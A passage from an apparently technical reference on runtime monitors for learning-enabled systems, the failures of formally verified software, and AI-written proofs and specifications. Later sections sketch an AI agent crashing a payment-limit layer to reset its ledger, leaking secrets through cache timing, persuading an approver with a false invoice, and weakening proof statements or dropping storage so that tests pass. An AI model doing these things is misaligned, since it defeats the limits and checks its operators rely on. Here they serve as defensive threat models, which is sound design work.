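Even a correct switch can be too cautious. Suppose the network could safely steer a car around an obstacle from 30 m away. If the backup can only brake, the monitor has to take over earlier, while the car still has room to stop. Miller and colleagues use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to learn when to switch, rewarding use of the network and penalising unsafe states. In most of their simulated scenarios, this gave the network control significantly more often than existing methods did. Their theorem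 applies to an optimal policy for a finite model of the machine, which a learning algorithm may not find.

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly accept some risk. Their drone's backup cuts the motors and opens a parachute. In training, the penalty is 1 for leaving the permitted area and α for opening the parachute. If α is 0.1, the best policy opens the parachute roughly when waiting carries more than a 10% chance of leaving the area. Such a policy may be sensible for a cheap drone over a field, but it doesn't guarantee the invariant.

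### TaxiNet: which errors matter?

The network in the car chose the commands, but in many systems the network only interprets camera images, and conventional code acts on the result. TaxiNet, an experimental network for aircraft on taxiways, estimates from an image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

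Nobody can write a formal definition of a correct reading for every possible picture. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, therefore left the camera and the network out of the model and calculated which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe:

1. They checked the controller and a model of the aircraft with perfect estimates, and found no violations.
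2. They let the estimates take any value at any time, so that the model could reach unsafe states.
3. An algorithm worked backwards from those states and removed every sequence of estimates that could lead to one.

The remaining sequences form a small state machine, which is the weakest assumption about the estimates that guarantees safety, so it doesn't exclude any sequence unnecessarily. In the coarsest version, with three ranges for position and three for heading, the controller and aircraft have 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 ranges for position, the controller and aircraft have 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

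The assumption allows harmless errors. Suppose the aircraft is centred and pointing straight, but the network reports that it is left of the line and pointing right. The controller steers straight, as it would with a correct report. If the network instead reports that the aircraft is left of the line and pointing straight, the controller turns right. In the coarse model, the aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right. Only three of the nine possible next reports make the controller turn left, and the other six lead to a violation.

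Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that the whole system stays within both limits if the estimates satisfy the assumption. They consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet's estimates do, so a monitor checks each estimate as the system runs and aborts the taxiing at the first one that violates the assumption. A model checker confirmed that the modelled system with this monitor never breaks either limit.

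The monitor may stop the aircraft often. Using error rates measured on 11,108 images, the researchers found that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. According to the paper's listed error rates, when the aircraft is left of the centre strip, the network estimates that it is centred 68% of the time. Together, the listed rates give about an 8% chance of an abort by the second estimate in the coarse model. The monitor provides the safety here, and a more accurate network mainly reduces the number of stops.

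The monitor never receives the aircraft's true position. Its seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the model aircraft can safely reach, so in effect it calculates where the aircraft should be from a known starting point and the commands since then. If the tyres slip and the aircraft turns less than the model predicts, that calculation is wrong, and the aircraft could leave the taxiway even though none of the estimates were forbidden.

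### A collision-avoidance network in flight

In 2021, Boeing demonstrated a collision-avoidance network on a Cessna Caravan at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the network, which has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and takes the speeds, headings and relative positions of two aircraft as input. The system runs the network repeatedly to produce a path of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, in less than 60 milliseconds. Because the output is a complete path rather than a stream of rudder commands, other software can check it before the aircraft follows it.

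In 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network steered its aircraft clear of the other one and back to its route. In most of the failures, the two aircraft started so close together that a conflict was inevitable. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the network needs a safety layer.

Collins Aerospace built a controller of this kind, a safety layer, for the flight demonstration. Cofer (2023) explains how it works in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. When an alert warns of an approaching aircraft, the network and a conventional backup planner each propose a path. The safety layer predicts the other aircraft's path and the Cessna's path under each plan, assesses whether the two would stay far enough apart, and selects a plan for the autopilot.

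Analyzing the network with a verification tool showed why the layer was needed. When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart, the network always turned away, as intended. But it didn't turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The 98% success rate didn't reveal this fault, but a layer that predicts the path resulting from the network's plan can reject that plan.

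The run-time assurance layer in the flight demonstration can keep the autopilot from following a bad plan, but only if it predicts the other aircraft's path correctly. The network's designers assumed an intruder that neither changes course nor reacts. If a real one turns towards the Cessna, both plans may fail. The backup also can't help in encounters that begin too close, because they start outside the set of recoverable states. The talk abstract *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* therefore overstates the protection when it describes run-time assurance as guaranteeing the absence of unintended behaviour. The flights show that the network, the planners and the autopilot can work together on a real aircraft. Cofer also lists a test case with a deliberately defective network in the slides, but doesn't say whether it was flown or only simulated.

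### Shared sensors, missing fallbacks and switching back

If the network and the monitor both use a camera that overestimates the distance to the wall by 15 m, the monitor switches to the verified controller 15 m too late. Designers can add a known maximum error to the required gap, but a blinded camera's error has no maximum.

An earlier Collins project used several sensors for this reason. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing aircraft with three monitors that estimate its distance from the centre line. One uses satellite positioning, one finds the line in camera images with conventional software, and one uses measured accelerations. A selector uses the estimate with the least uncertainty. In one test, a network trained only on morning images steered the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep it safe.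 The monitors aren't fully independent, though. The camera monitor can reset the satellite monitor's position, and the acceleration monitor starts from the best available estimate, so one monitor's error can spread to the others.

Sometimes no safe fallback is available. The TaxiNet analysis ends when the aircraft aborts, but an aircraft that stops on a runway may be in the path of another that is landing. Cofer's design can therefore order the aircraft to slow down before it orders a halt, which gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Most aircraft can't stop in the air. They can circle, but this uses fuel and so reduces the number of airports within reach. A parachute is a poor fallback over a motorway because the aircraft could come down in traffic.

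Cofer also asks whether engineers can always make the monitor and the backup simpler than the network. When a drone makes an emergency landing, for example, the monitor must recognise people on the ground, and that may require another neural network.

The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control to the network. If it does so as soon as the backup has braked enough to make the gap slightly larger than necessary, the network can accelerate and trigger the brakes again. The car then lurches towards the wall but never hits it, because every handover respects the invariant. A second threshold prevents the lurching, for example by returning control only when there are 10 m to spare. The cause of the intervention may also persist, so Cofer's taxiing design checks whether the camera images resemble the training data before it returns control to the network. The parachute avoids the problem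 because it can't be repacked during the flight.

### Foundation models in physical systems

Large general-purpose models now help robots, cars and drones interpret scenes and plan. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out an agenda for making such systems safe. They adopt Simplex, which they describe as separating capability from authority. The model may propose anything it is capable of, but it has authority to act only while the monitored conditions hold. They would correct individual bad actions with a filter or shield, and switch to the backup controller when the assumptions behind the model's use fail. They call verifying an unrestricted general-purpose model a "valuable grand challenge", but think it shouldn't delay the use of systems whose safety can come from the surrounding architecture.

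Engineers might find in tests that a drone's landings go wrong when the model's uncertainty score exceeds 0.3, and set the monitor to switch controllers at that score. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. A model can also be wrong when its uncertainty score is low. If it leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, the planner can choose a route that is safe according to the description, and the vehicle can still hit the pedestrian.

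The agenda's four main challenges are writing specifications, connecting a model's description of the world to reality, combining different kinds of evidence, and certifying systems that change. They don't include finding a safe backup. Its examples of backups, such as emergency braking, hovering and restricted speed, suit machines that can slow down or wait. But the backup may be the hardest part to design for a household robot carrying a person down the stairs.

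### What is the backup for an action nobody can undo?

A software agent can usually fall back easily on stopping. The HALT action suggested earlier for the invoice agent is an example. But stopping only prevents effects that haven't happened yet. Once a payment has reached a swindler's account and the money has moved on, no controller can return the system to a safe state.

The invariant still applies if "safe" includes the ability to finish or undo the work without the agent. Suppose an agent moves supplier records to a new database by deleting each record from the old one before writing it to the new one. Stopping the agent between these steps is unsafe because a record would be lost. If the agent must instead copy each record first and delete the original only after the layer has checked the copy, the layer can stop the agent at any moment without losing data.

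For payments, the equivalent of braking distance is the time needed to detect and cancel a bad one. Suppose the finance department needs up to four hours to spot a forged invoice and ten minutes to cancel a payment. If the layer holds each payment for four hours and ten minutes, staff can still cancel a forged one before it is sent. As with the wet road, this figure depends on an assumption that can change. Nobody checks invoices on a public holiday, so the layer would send the forged payment on schedule unless it required someone to approve it first. Holding payments also makes urgent ones late.

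A refund is a weaker backup because it depends on the recipient's cooperation. Where an action can't be reliably reversed, the layer can limit the damage instead, as the daily limit of 1,000 does. Such a limit is harder to set for information because one email can disclose an entire customer list. No later action can undo that disclosure, so the layer has to decide correctly before the email is sent.

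## How have systems with proofs fared in practice?

A layer that checks emails before they are sent can't recall one it wrongly lets through, so it matters how often verified software turns out to be wrong. The evidence comes mainly from replicated databases, an operating-system kernel and a military helicopter, none of which contained an AI. In each case, people looked for faults in a system with a proof.

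### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. The first, IronFleet, uses the proof method described in the previous sections. The second, Verdi, implements Raft, a protocol that servers use to agree on the order of commands. The third, Chapar, gives a weaker guarantee, roughly that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause.

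The researchers read the code and specifications for unstated assumptions. They also ran the servers while a tool duplicated network packets, left disk writes half finished and made system calls fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They found 16 in all:

| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting code | 11 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request | The server crashes |
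| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification doesn't require the server to carry out each request only once | A server that repeats requests would pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool overlooked a message that the prover had crashed | Any program passes verification |

Connecting code is the unproved code that links a verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang, and some had more serious effects. If a Verdi client put a line break inside a request, the server treated the rest of the text as a second command. Verdi also erased its old saved state before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

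One crash occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified function. The function correctly lists the entries that a server has missed, but it uses a little more memory for each one. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory. The proof didn't rule out this crash because it didn't model memory use.

The IronFleet program discards repeated requests, but its specification doesn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated this by changing seven lines to disable the feature, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug. An invoice layer that relied on this proof could still pay the same 80 twice.

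The faults in the tools lay outside the software that reasons about proofs. IronFleet came with incompatible library files that crashed the prover. The build tool read the verifier's first message, which listed no errors, and stopped reading before the message about the crash, so it reported success even for a program that asserted something false.

In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in how the three systems implement their protocols. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of those 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The counts aren't directly comparable because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. Still, protocols are hard to implement, so finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs removed the class of fault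 they covered.

This is because a bug survives in verified code only if the specification or the verifier has a matching fault that hides it, whereas in connecting code a single mistake is enough. Tests of compilers show a similar pattern. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 in CompCert, which has a proof of correctness. Yet according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, six years of processor time spent testing CompCert revealed none of the errors in the middle stages of translation that the study found in every other compiler.

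### What seL4's proofs assume

seL4, the small kernel that BriefCASE uses to separate components, has the longest record. When Klein (2009) presented its first proof, it showed that the kernel's C code implements its specification. Later proofs cover three security properties. One program can't change another's data without permission (integrity), learn its secrets (confidentiality) or interfere with its access to resources (availability). Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the original proof at 11 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C. He adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling a specification roughly quadruples the work.

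The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains unproved. Compared with 2009, the list has changed like this:

| Assumption | 2009 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler translates the C code correctly | Assumed | A tool checks the compiled code, on supported processors |
| About 340 lines of assembly code are correct | Assumed | Assumed |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code are correct | Assumed | Assumed, although an earlier version had a partial proof |
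| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | Assumed | Assumed |
| The hardware works as its documentation describes | Assumed | Assumed |

The stronger claims rest on additional assumptions. The security proofs hold only if the system is configured correctly, for example without giving two isolated programs write access to each other's memory. In some configurations, a verified program now sets up these permissions from a written description. The confidentiality proof also excludes timing channels, through which one program can get information from how long another's work takes. Sison (2026) describes efforts to include these channels in the proofs, but notes that software could not close all of them on some x86 and Arm processors. The proofs also cover only one processor core, so they don't apply if a user turns on a second.

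The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, while every class of unverified code in the kernel has had some. The Foundation has an interest in this claim, but the code and proofs are open for anyone to check.

A verified kernel can still crash if an assumption behind its proof fails. In March 2026, Heiser wrote that, given its assumptions, the seL4 proof means "no kernel exceptions, crashes or other undefined behavior". That July, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) described a critical fault in all previous versions for certain 32-bit Arm configurations, including verified ones. A program could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to perform cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer mapped. The fault did not contradict the proof, which assumed that cache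 maintenance works.

Extending a proof can also reveal faults. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) reports that two people independently found an error in the handling of timer registers while working on an integrity proof. Work on proofs for configurations that previously had none also revealed several of the faults fixed in July 2026.

### A helicopter and its attackers

Most of the evidence about seL4 comes from ordinary use and testing, but HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, paid professionals to attack its systems. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes the programme's work on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about 32 feet long that can fly with or without a pilot.

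The helicopter's mission computer communicates with the ground and manages the camera, while its flight computer controls the aircraft and has no direct contact with the outside world. Engineers put seL4 on the mission computer to isolate untrusted software, such as the camera's, from critical software. They rewrote much of the critical software in Ivory, a language that rules out common memory errors. They used AGREE to prove that, in a model of the system, the helicopter obeys only ground stations with sufficient authority.

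Much remained unproved. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such a proof. The team accepted this because the mission computer shielded the flight computer. The tool that generated the system from its architecture was also mostly unverified.

The attackers, known as the Red Team, received all the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and binaries. They had broken into the original helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory faults in third-party components. Later in the programme, they could also attack from the less critical software on board. They found no exploitable vulnerability in the re-engineered parts. In flight tests, neither an infected USB device nor sabotaged camera software affected the rest of the aircraft.

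This is strong evidence for the architecture as a whole, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from proof, because the team changed the kernel, programming language, authentication and system layout together. A safe language would probably have removed many of the original memory faults even without proofs. For the test, Cofer and colleagues also assumed that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, so the design could not resist an attacker with a stolen identity.

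### A proven protocol in unproven programs

Raft itself has a written proof, a model check and a machine-checked proof. In 2026, Lim and two colleagues at Antithesis reported bugs in every Raft implementation they had tested, including HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft. Antithesis sells a testing platform, which the report also advertises. The report gives details only for HashiCorp Raft, but the bug report and test program for that implementation are public.

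The test sends random commands to three servers, and each server computes a running checksum of the commands it has carried out. After the same number of commands, the checksums must match. In one run they matched for 243 commands, but then one server carried out a different 244th command from the other two. Network disturbances alone were enough to cause such failures.

HashiCorp's most serious bug came from an attempt to make the program respond faster. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader, and its model treats a server's handling of a message as a single step. HashiCorp's program handles most messages one at a time, but it processes heartbeats (signals that a leader is still active) in a separate thread. Suppose server A still believes it leads term 5, while B already leads term 6:

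1. A receives a command and starts to record it.
2. B's heartbeat arrives and changes A's term number to 6.
3. A finishes recording its command, now labelled term 6, and sends it to the others.
4. B records a different command in the same position, also labelled term 6.

The label no longer distinguishes the two commands, so some servers carry out A's command and others carry out B's. The cause is similar to that of the invoice layer's first race, in which a second request came between a check and the action that relied on it.

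The other two bugs made servers stop working. In one, after an interrupted leadership handover, a server that later became leader again could refuse all commands until somebody restarted it. In the other, a server that received a full copy of the leader's state kept its outdated log, which made it reject the next update and request the copy again in an endless loop. Raft's TLA+ specification covers neither handovers nor full copies.

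Lim's conclusion that even with machine-checked proofs, "you're verifying the model and not the implementation itself" is true of the four programs named, but not of all verified systems. Verdi's proof covers its Raft code, and Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs there, although Verdi's connecting code and runtime had eight bugs. The two studies used different tests, so they aren't a controlled comparison, but they suggest that proving the code, rather than only the design, prevents errors like HashiCorp's first.

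### Four causes and the checks that catch them

These failures have four main causes, and each calls for a different check:

| Cause | Example | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A false assumption | Verdi expects whole requests from the network; seL4 expects cache maintenance to work | Make the network, disk and system calls misbehave in tests, or extend the proof to the assumed code |
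| A wrong or incomplete specification | IronFleet's allows repeated requests; Raft's leaves out handovers | Break the program deliberately and see whether it still passes; ask somebody else to derive consequences of the specification |
| Code that departs from the model | HashiCorp handles heartbeats in a separate thread | Prove refinement, or compare the running program with the model under random faults |
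| A fault in the tools | IronFleet's build tool reports success after a crash | Give the tools a false statement and confirm that they reject it |

A specification can also be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) reports that one function in a specification for libcrux, a verified cryptography library, had a rounding error. The firm is in a bitter dispute with the library's maintainers, so its account deserves some caution, but anyone can check the claim against the published standard.

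Some bugs fit two rows. For example, HashiCorp's endless copying bug breaks a rule that the Raft paper states in prose but the TLA+ specification omits, so even a perfect refinement proof against that specification would not have ruled it out.

Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. It misses a function that ran out of memory, a verifier that reported success when a user interrupted it, and an assertion that could never fail. They designed the tests after finding the bugs, so this result is weak evidence of how many new bugs the tests would find.

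### What changes when the component inside is an AI?

seL4's proof already covers an AI, because it treats every user program much as the PocketFlow proof treats the AI. According to a post on the seL4 mailing list, it lets such a program do anything at all to the memory and registers it can reach, in any order.

The record of how rarely these systems fail is harder to apply to AI agents, because most of the failures depended on chance events. The study lists a client's input as the trigger for only two of the 11 bugs in connecting code. The rest needed something like a crash, a lost packet or a server that had fallen far behind. An agent that can only send requests might never trigger these bugs, but one that can affect the machine around the layer may be able to create those conditions itself.

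One of Verdi's bugs shows how an agent could exceed its spending limit. When a server restarted and couldn't open its saved state, it assumed there was none, even if the operating system had only reached its limit on open files. Suppose the invoice layer makes the same mistake with its ledger and shares a computer with the agent. After spending 1,000, the agent opens files until the system refuses to open more, then sends a malformed request that crashes the layer. The layer restarts with a total of 0, and the agent can spend another 1,000. It could repeat this every day. The remedy is to refuse all payments when the ledger is unreadable and to run the agent on a separate machine.

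HACMS is the closest precedent because its attackers had the source code and could start from inside the system. However, they were people with a limited budget, and the untrusted camera software could only send data. An AI agent can also write to the person who approves its payments and give a persuasive reason for a false invoice. If the person approves it, that approval is, in HACMS terms, a legitimate command from an authorised user.

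An attacker can also use a published list of assumptions to decide where to search. In a later 2026 release, announced in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the project audited code that the proofs don't cover and fixed faults in unverified configurations. It thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the faults, but didn't say whether a model had found them. The audit, which didn't test the verified core, shows that a determined search of the unproved parts can still find faults in a kernel that people have studied for 17 years.

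Limiting what a component may do gives some protection even against faults that nobody has found. A program could trigger the cache crash in seL4 only if it had permission to map and unmap memory in a particular way. The two standard frameworks for building systems on seL4 don't give components that permission, so systems built with them were safe from the fault before anyone knew about it. This is another reason to let the invoice agent make only two narrow requests instead of giving it a shell.

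Designers can rank the remaining assumptions by how much the agent can influence them. An agent has little influence over boot code that ran before it started, but it fully controls the timing of its own work. If it has read a password, it could leak it to another program on the same processor by varying how heavily it uses the cache, and seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't rule this out. The payment limit would still hold, since a timing signal can't change the ledger. But where secrecy matters, the agent shouldn't share a processor with any program that can send data out.

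## Who checks the specification when AI writes the proofs?

The original seL4 proof took 11 person-years, and IronFleet's took nearly four. By late 2026, AI could do most of this kind of work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

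Nobody has to read AI-written proofs line by line to trust the result. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, said in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) that a user needs to trust only Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Separate checkers, two of them verified, can recheck the same proof.

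People do have to read the statement that the proof establishes. In mathematics, that statement is often short and settled in advance. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, fits on one line:

ζ(s) = 0 ∧ s ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} ⇒ Re(s) = ½

A reader also needs the definition of the function ζ, but mathematicians agreed on both long ago.

In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported a success that didn't depend on a complete statement of what the software should do. He said that after a couple of short prompts, the model Opus 5.5 translated the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, into Lean and sometimes TLA+, which led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose employer sells verification, accept in *The proof is in the spec* that the bugs were real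 but note that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. An engineer can confirm each bug by reproducing it, without relying on the model's specification, but would need a complete statement of what the SDK should do to claim that no bugs remain. Responding to the excitement over Cherny's post, Wayne (2026) makes a similar point in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, that you need to have a property before you can verify it.

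Some software does have a short, agreed statement. A compression program must return exactly the data it received:

decompress(compress(x)) = x

*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly optimised such a program, lean-zip, while Lean rechecked the proof after every change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust. A control layer is harder to specify. The invoice rules fit in a sentence or two of English, but specifying them has already required decisions about time zones, held payments, repeated approvals and crashes.

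### Correct proofs of useless statements

A specification that a model writes from the code can repeat the code's mistakes. Suppose an agent has a daily payment limit of 1,000, but the programmer mistakenly compares each payment, instead of the day's total, with the limit. A model then reads the program and writes the specification: "The layer pays a proposal exactly when its amount is at most 1,000." The proof shows only that the program matches this description, and the agent can still pay 1,000 twenty times a day.

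A vacuous specification is true without constraining the behaviour it was written for. For example, the rule "When the layer is halted and awaiting approval, no money leaves" is vacuous because Halted and Awaiting approval are separate modes, so the layer is never in both. A layer that kept paying small invoices after a stop order would satisfy this rule.

The choice of data type alone can make a formal statement vacuous. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a test of how faithfully models translate mathematics into Lean. The original text contained the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

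Other specifications constrain the system but don't rule out a harmful case. The approval formula near the start of this reference requires an earlier approval with the same invoice and amount, but it doesn't mention the account. The agent could get 400 approved for a real supplier and then send it to a swindler's account. Lorica describes a similar omission, where a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed every test.

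### Testing the specification itself

The remedy for a specification that repeats the code is to have a person or model write the properties from the English rules and the interface table, without seeing the code. In the example above, the specification would then require the day's payments to total at most 1,000, and the proof would fail because the program checks only individual payments.

An engineer can check a rule for vacuity by having the model checker try to prove that the rule's condition never occurs. The proof would succeed for the rule about a layer that is both halted and awaiting approval, so that rule is useless. If the condition can occur, the checker returns a trace that leads to it, and a reviewer can see when the rule applies.

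Another check, which Sharma used on the hotel-card model, is to break the system on purpose and see whether verification fails. IronSpec, a 2024 system by Goldweber and colleagues, uses such changes, called mutations, to test specifications. Here are three for the invoice machine, with the results of checking them against the invariant spent + reserved ≤ 1,000:

| Deliberate fault | Result | What the result shows |
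|---|---|---|
| The limit check ignores reserved money | Fails | The invariant catches this fault |
| Restart sets *spent* to 0 | Passes | The invariant limits the layer's counter, not the money sent |
| Approve pays a different account | Passes | No rule mentions accounts |

The second row shows a weakness in a specification that looked complete. After paying 1,000 and restarting, the broken machine can pay another 1,000 while the invariant stays true. The engineer can fix this by adding a variable that counts every order the bank receives during the day and putting the limit on that variable. No action of the layer can reduce it.

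Once the properties are good enough, the team should freeze them before anyone writes the code. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. For example, an agent that can't prove the daily limit holds might add "unless the layer has restarted". According to Moon and Varshney, the ATLAS toolkit prevents this by freezing contracts before a model writes the implementation. A frozen contract can still be wrong, as some of the flight-control requirements were, so the team needs a way to change it. The person who approves the change shouldn't be under pressure to finish the proof.

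The finance department can't review temporal logic, but it can say whether a particular sequence of events should be possible. Engineers can collect its answers and compare them with the specification. This comparison uses the approval formula:

| Trace | Finance department | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Approve 400 to Smith; pay Smith 400 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Approve 400 to Smith; pay Jones 400 for the same invoice | Forbidden | Allowed |
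| Approve 400 to Smith; pay Smith 400 twice | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Pay Smith 50 without approval | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay Smith 51 without approval | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Five short traces expose two faults. A set of traces should include cases near the boundaries of a rule, such as 50 and 51. It should also include ordinary payments that must go through, because a specification that forbids everything would correctly reject every forbidden trace. Tools can search for traces that one version of a specification allows and another forbids, so the reviewer checks only the cases that matter.

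### The pipeline behind the PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney combined several of these checks in the AI pipeline that wrote their PocketFlow proofs. It has seven phases:

1. Map the agent's graph and list what the proof must show for each move.
2. Write a contract for the interface between the nodes.
3. Generate the specification, the model and the proof.
4. Put them through three gates.
5. Run Dafny on the complete proof.
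6. If the proof fails, classify the cause.
7. Repair the proof file, and return to the gates.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the writing and reasoning. In the third phase, Opus wrote the safety property first, using the interface contract and a template of typical rules, without access to the implementation. The pipeline then locked the property and gave Opus the code so that it could write the rest.

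The gates work as follows:

- **Resolution.** The Dafny files must parse and type-check within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The pipeline strips the inductive invariant down to a basic well-formedness condition and empties the proofs. Verification must now fail. If it succeeded, there would have been nothing to prove.
- **Discrimination.** A model adds a plausible mistake to the proof file, and verification must fail again.

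Moon and Varshney made four runs, covering two example agents, each with and without the rule against seeing the code. Every path passed all three gates, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

One of the specifications was nevertheless partly vacuous. The second agent fetches documents from an approved list, but the template had fields only for files read and tools called. Without access to the code, the model recorded each fetched document as a tool call, so the template's rule that the agent calls only approved tools also covered documents. With access to the code, the model identified a separate field for documents and left the list of tool calls empty. A rule about every item on a list is automatically true when the list is empty, so this rule held in every state and did not restrict which documents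 the agent fetched.

The gates missed this because their mutations change only the proof file. They test whether the proof is trivial, but not whether each safety rule restricts the system's behavior. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every list a rule refers to can become non-empty. In the invoice layer, this would catch a rule requiring every logged payment to have an approval if the system never writes to the log.

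The result favours writing properties without seeing the code, but it comes from one agent. For the other agent, whose actions matched the template, access to the code made only small differences. The barrier was also incomplete, because a model that had explored the code wrote the interface contract, and information about the code could still reach the property's author through that contract. PocketFlow's code is public, so the model may also have seen it in training.

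### How well do models write specifications?

A high share of programs can pass verification even when the proofs establish little about them. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method that writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, which is a statement of what must be true when the program finishes. For those programs, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but not that they compute the right answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification.

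The figures are low partly because the example program in the prompt had no postcondition either. They also don't measure whether a postcondition is meaningful. The 1.9% test rejects a useful postcondition written directly into the program but accepts one that refers to an always-true definition.

The researchers' own system requires every proof to refer to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Some of these failures may be due to the translation or the tests rather than the specification.

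Post2Exe tests specifications more directly, by turning a postcondition into a small program and checking that it accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. For a program that should return the largest number in a list, the postcondition "the result is at least 0" fails because it accepts 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. Of 1,316 programs that were verified and had passed their tests, only 535 (41%) also passed a set of checks that included this one. Most of the other programs were probably correct, but their proofs established less than a reader would assume.

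*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models can specify whole systems. It gave them the source code of eleven real systems and asked for a TLA+ specification of each. Automatic measures check whether each specification has valid syntax, can be run, matches recorded executions of the real system, and satisfies given invariants. The best result for etcd's version of Raft matched only 15% of the code's actions.

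SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes a 2026 rerun in which leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on matching the real system and 41% on invariants. When the researchers asked Claude to specify etcd's program, it returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper. In ZooKeeper, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but a model's specification kept both, so it could count votes that the real system had discarded.

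Agents that can explore the code and run tools do much better. Specula, an agent that the benchmark's team built for this purpose, gets the maximum score on conformance and invariants. *SpecAgent* (2026), which writes specifications for C programs, improves completeness by revisiting earlier parts when verification or a critic finds a problem. VeriAct uses a similar loop for Java.

Even a perfect score on SysMoBench has two limitations. The comparison covers only behavior that occurred in the recorded runs, and in one case the recording omitted a lock operation. The benchmark also supplies the invariants, so it measures how well a model describes an existing system, not whether it can decide what the system should do.

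Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes a November 2026 project that divided the work similarly. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote TLA+ models of two Raft libraries, including HashiCorp's, in which Antithesis had found bugs. People chose which features to model and reviewed the safety properties. The team then alternated between model checking, testing the real programs and attempting proofs. Each activity exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models, and after repairs the team proved the core Raft safety properties for both designs. Experts had agreed on how to state these properties years before, as they had with the Riemann hypothesis.

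### Shared error

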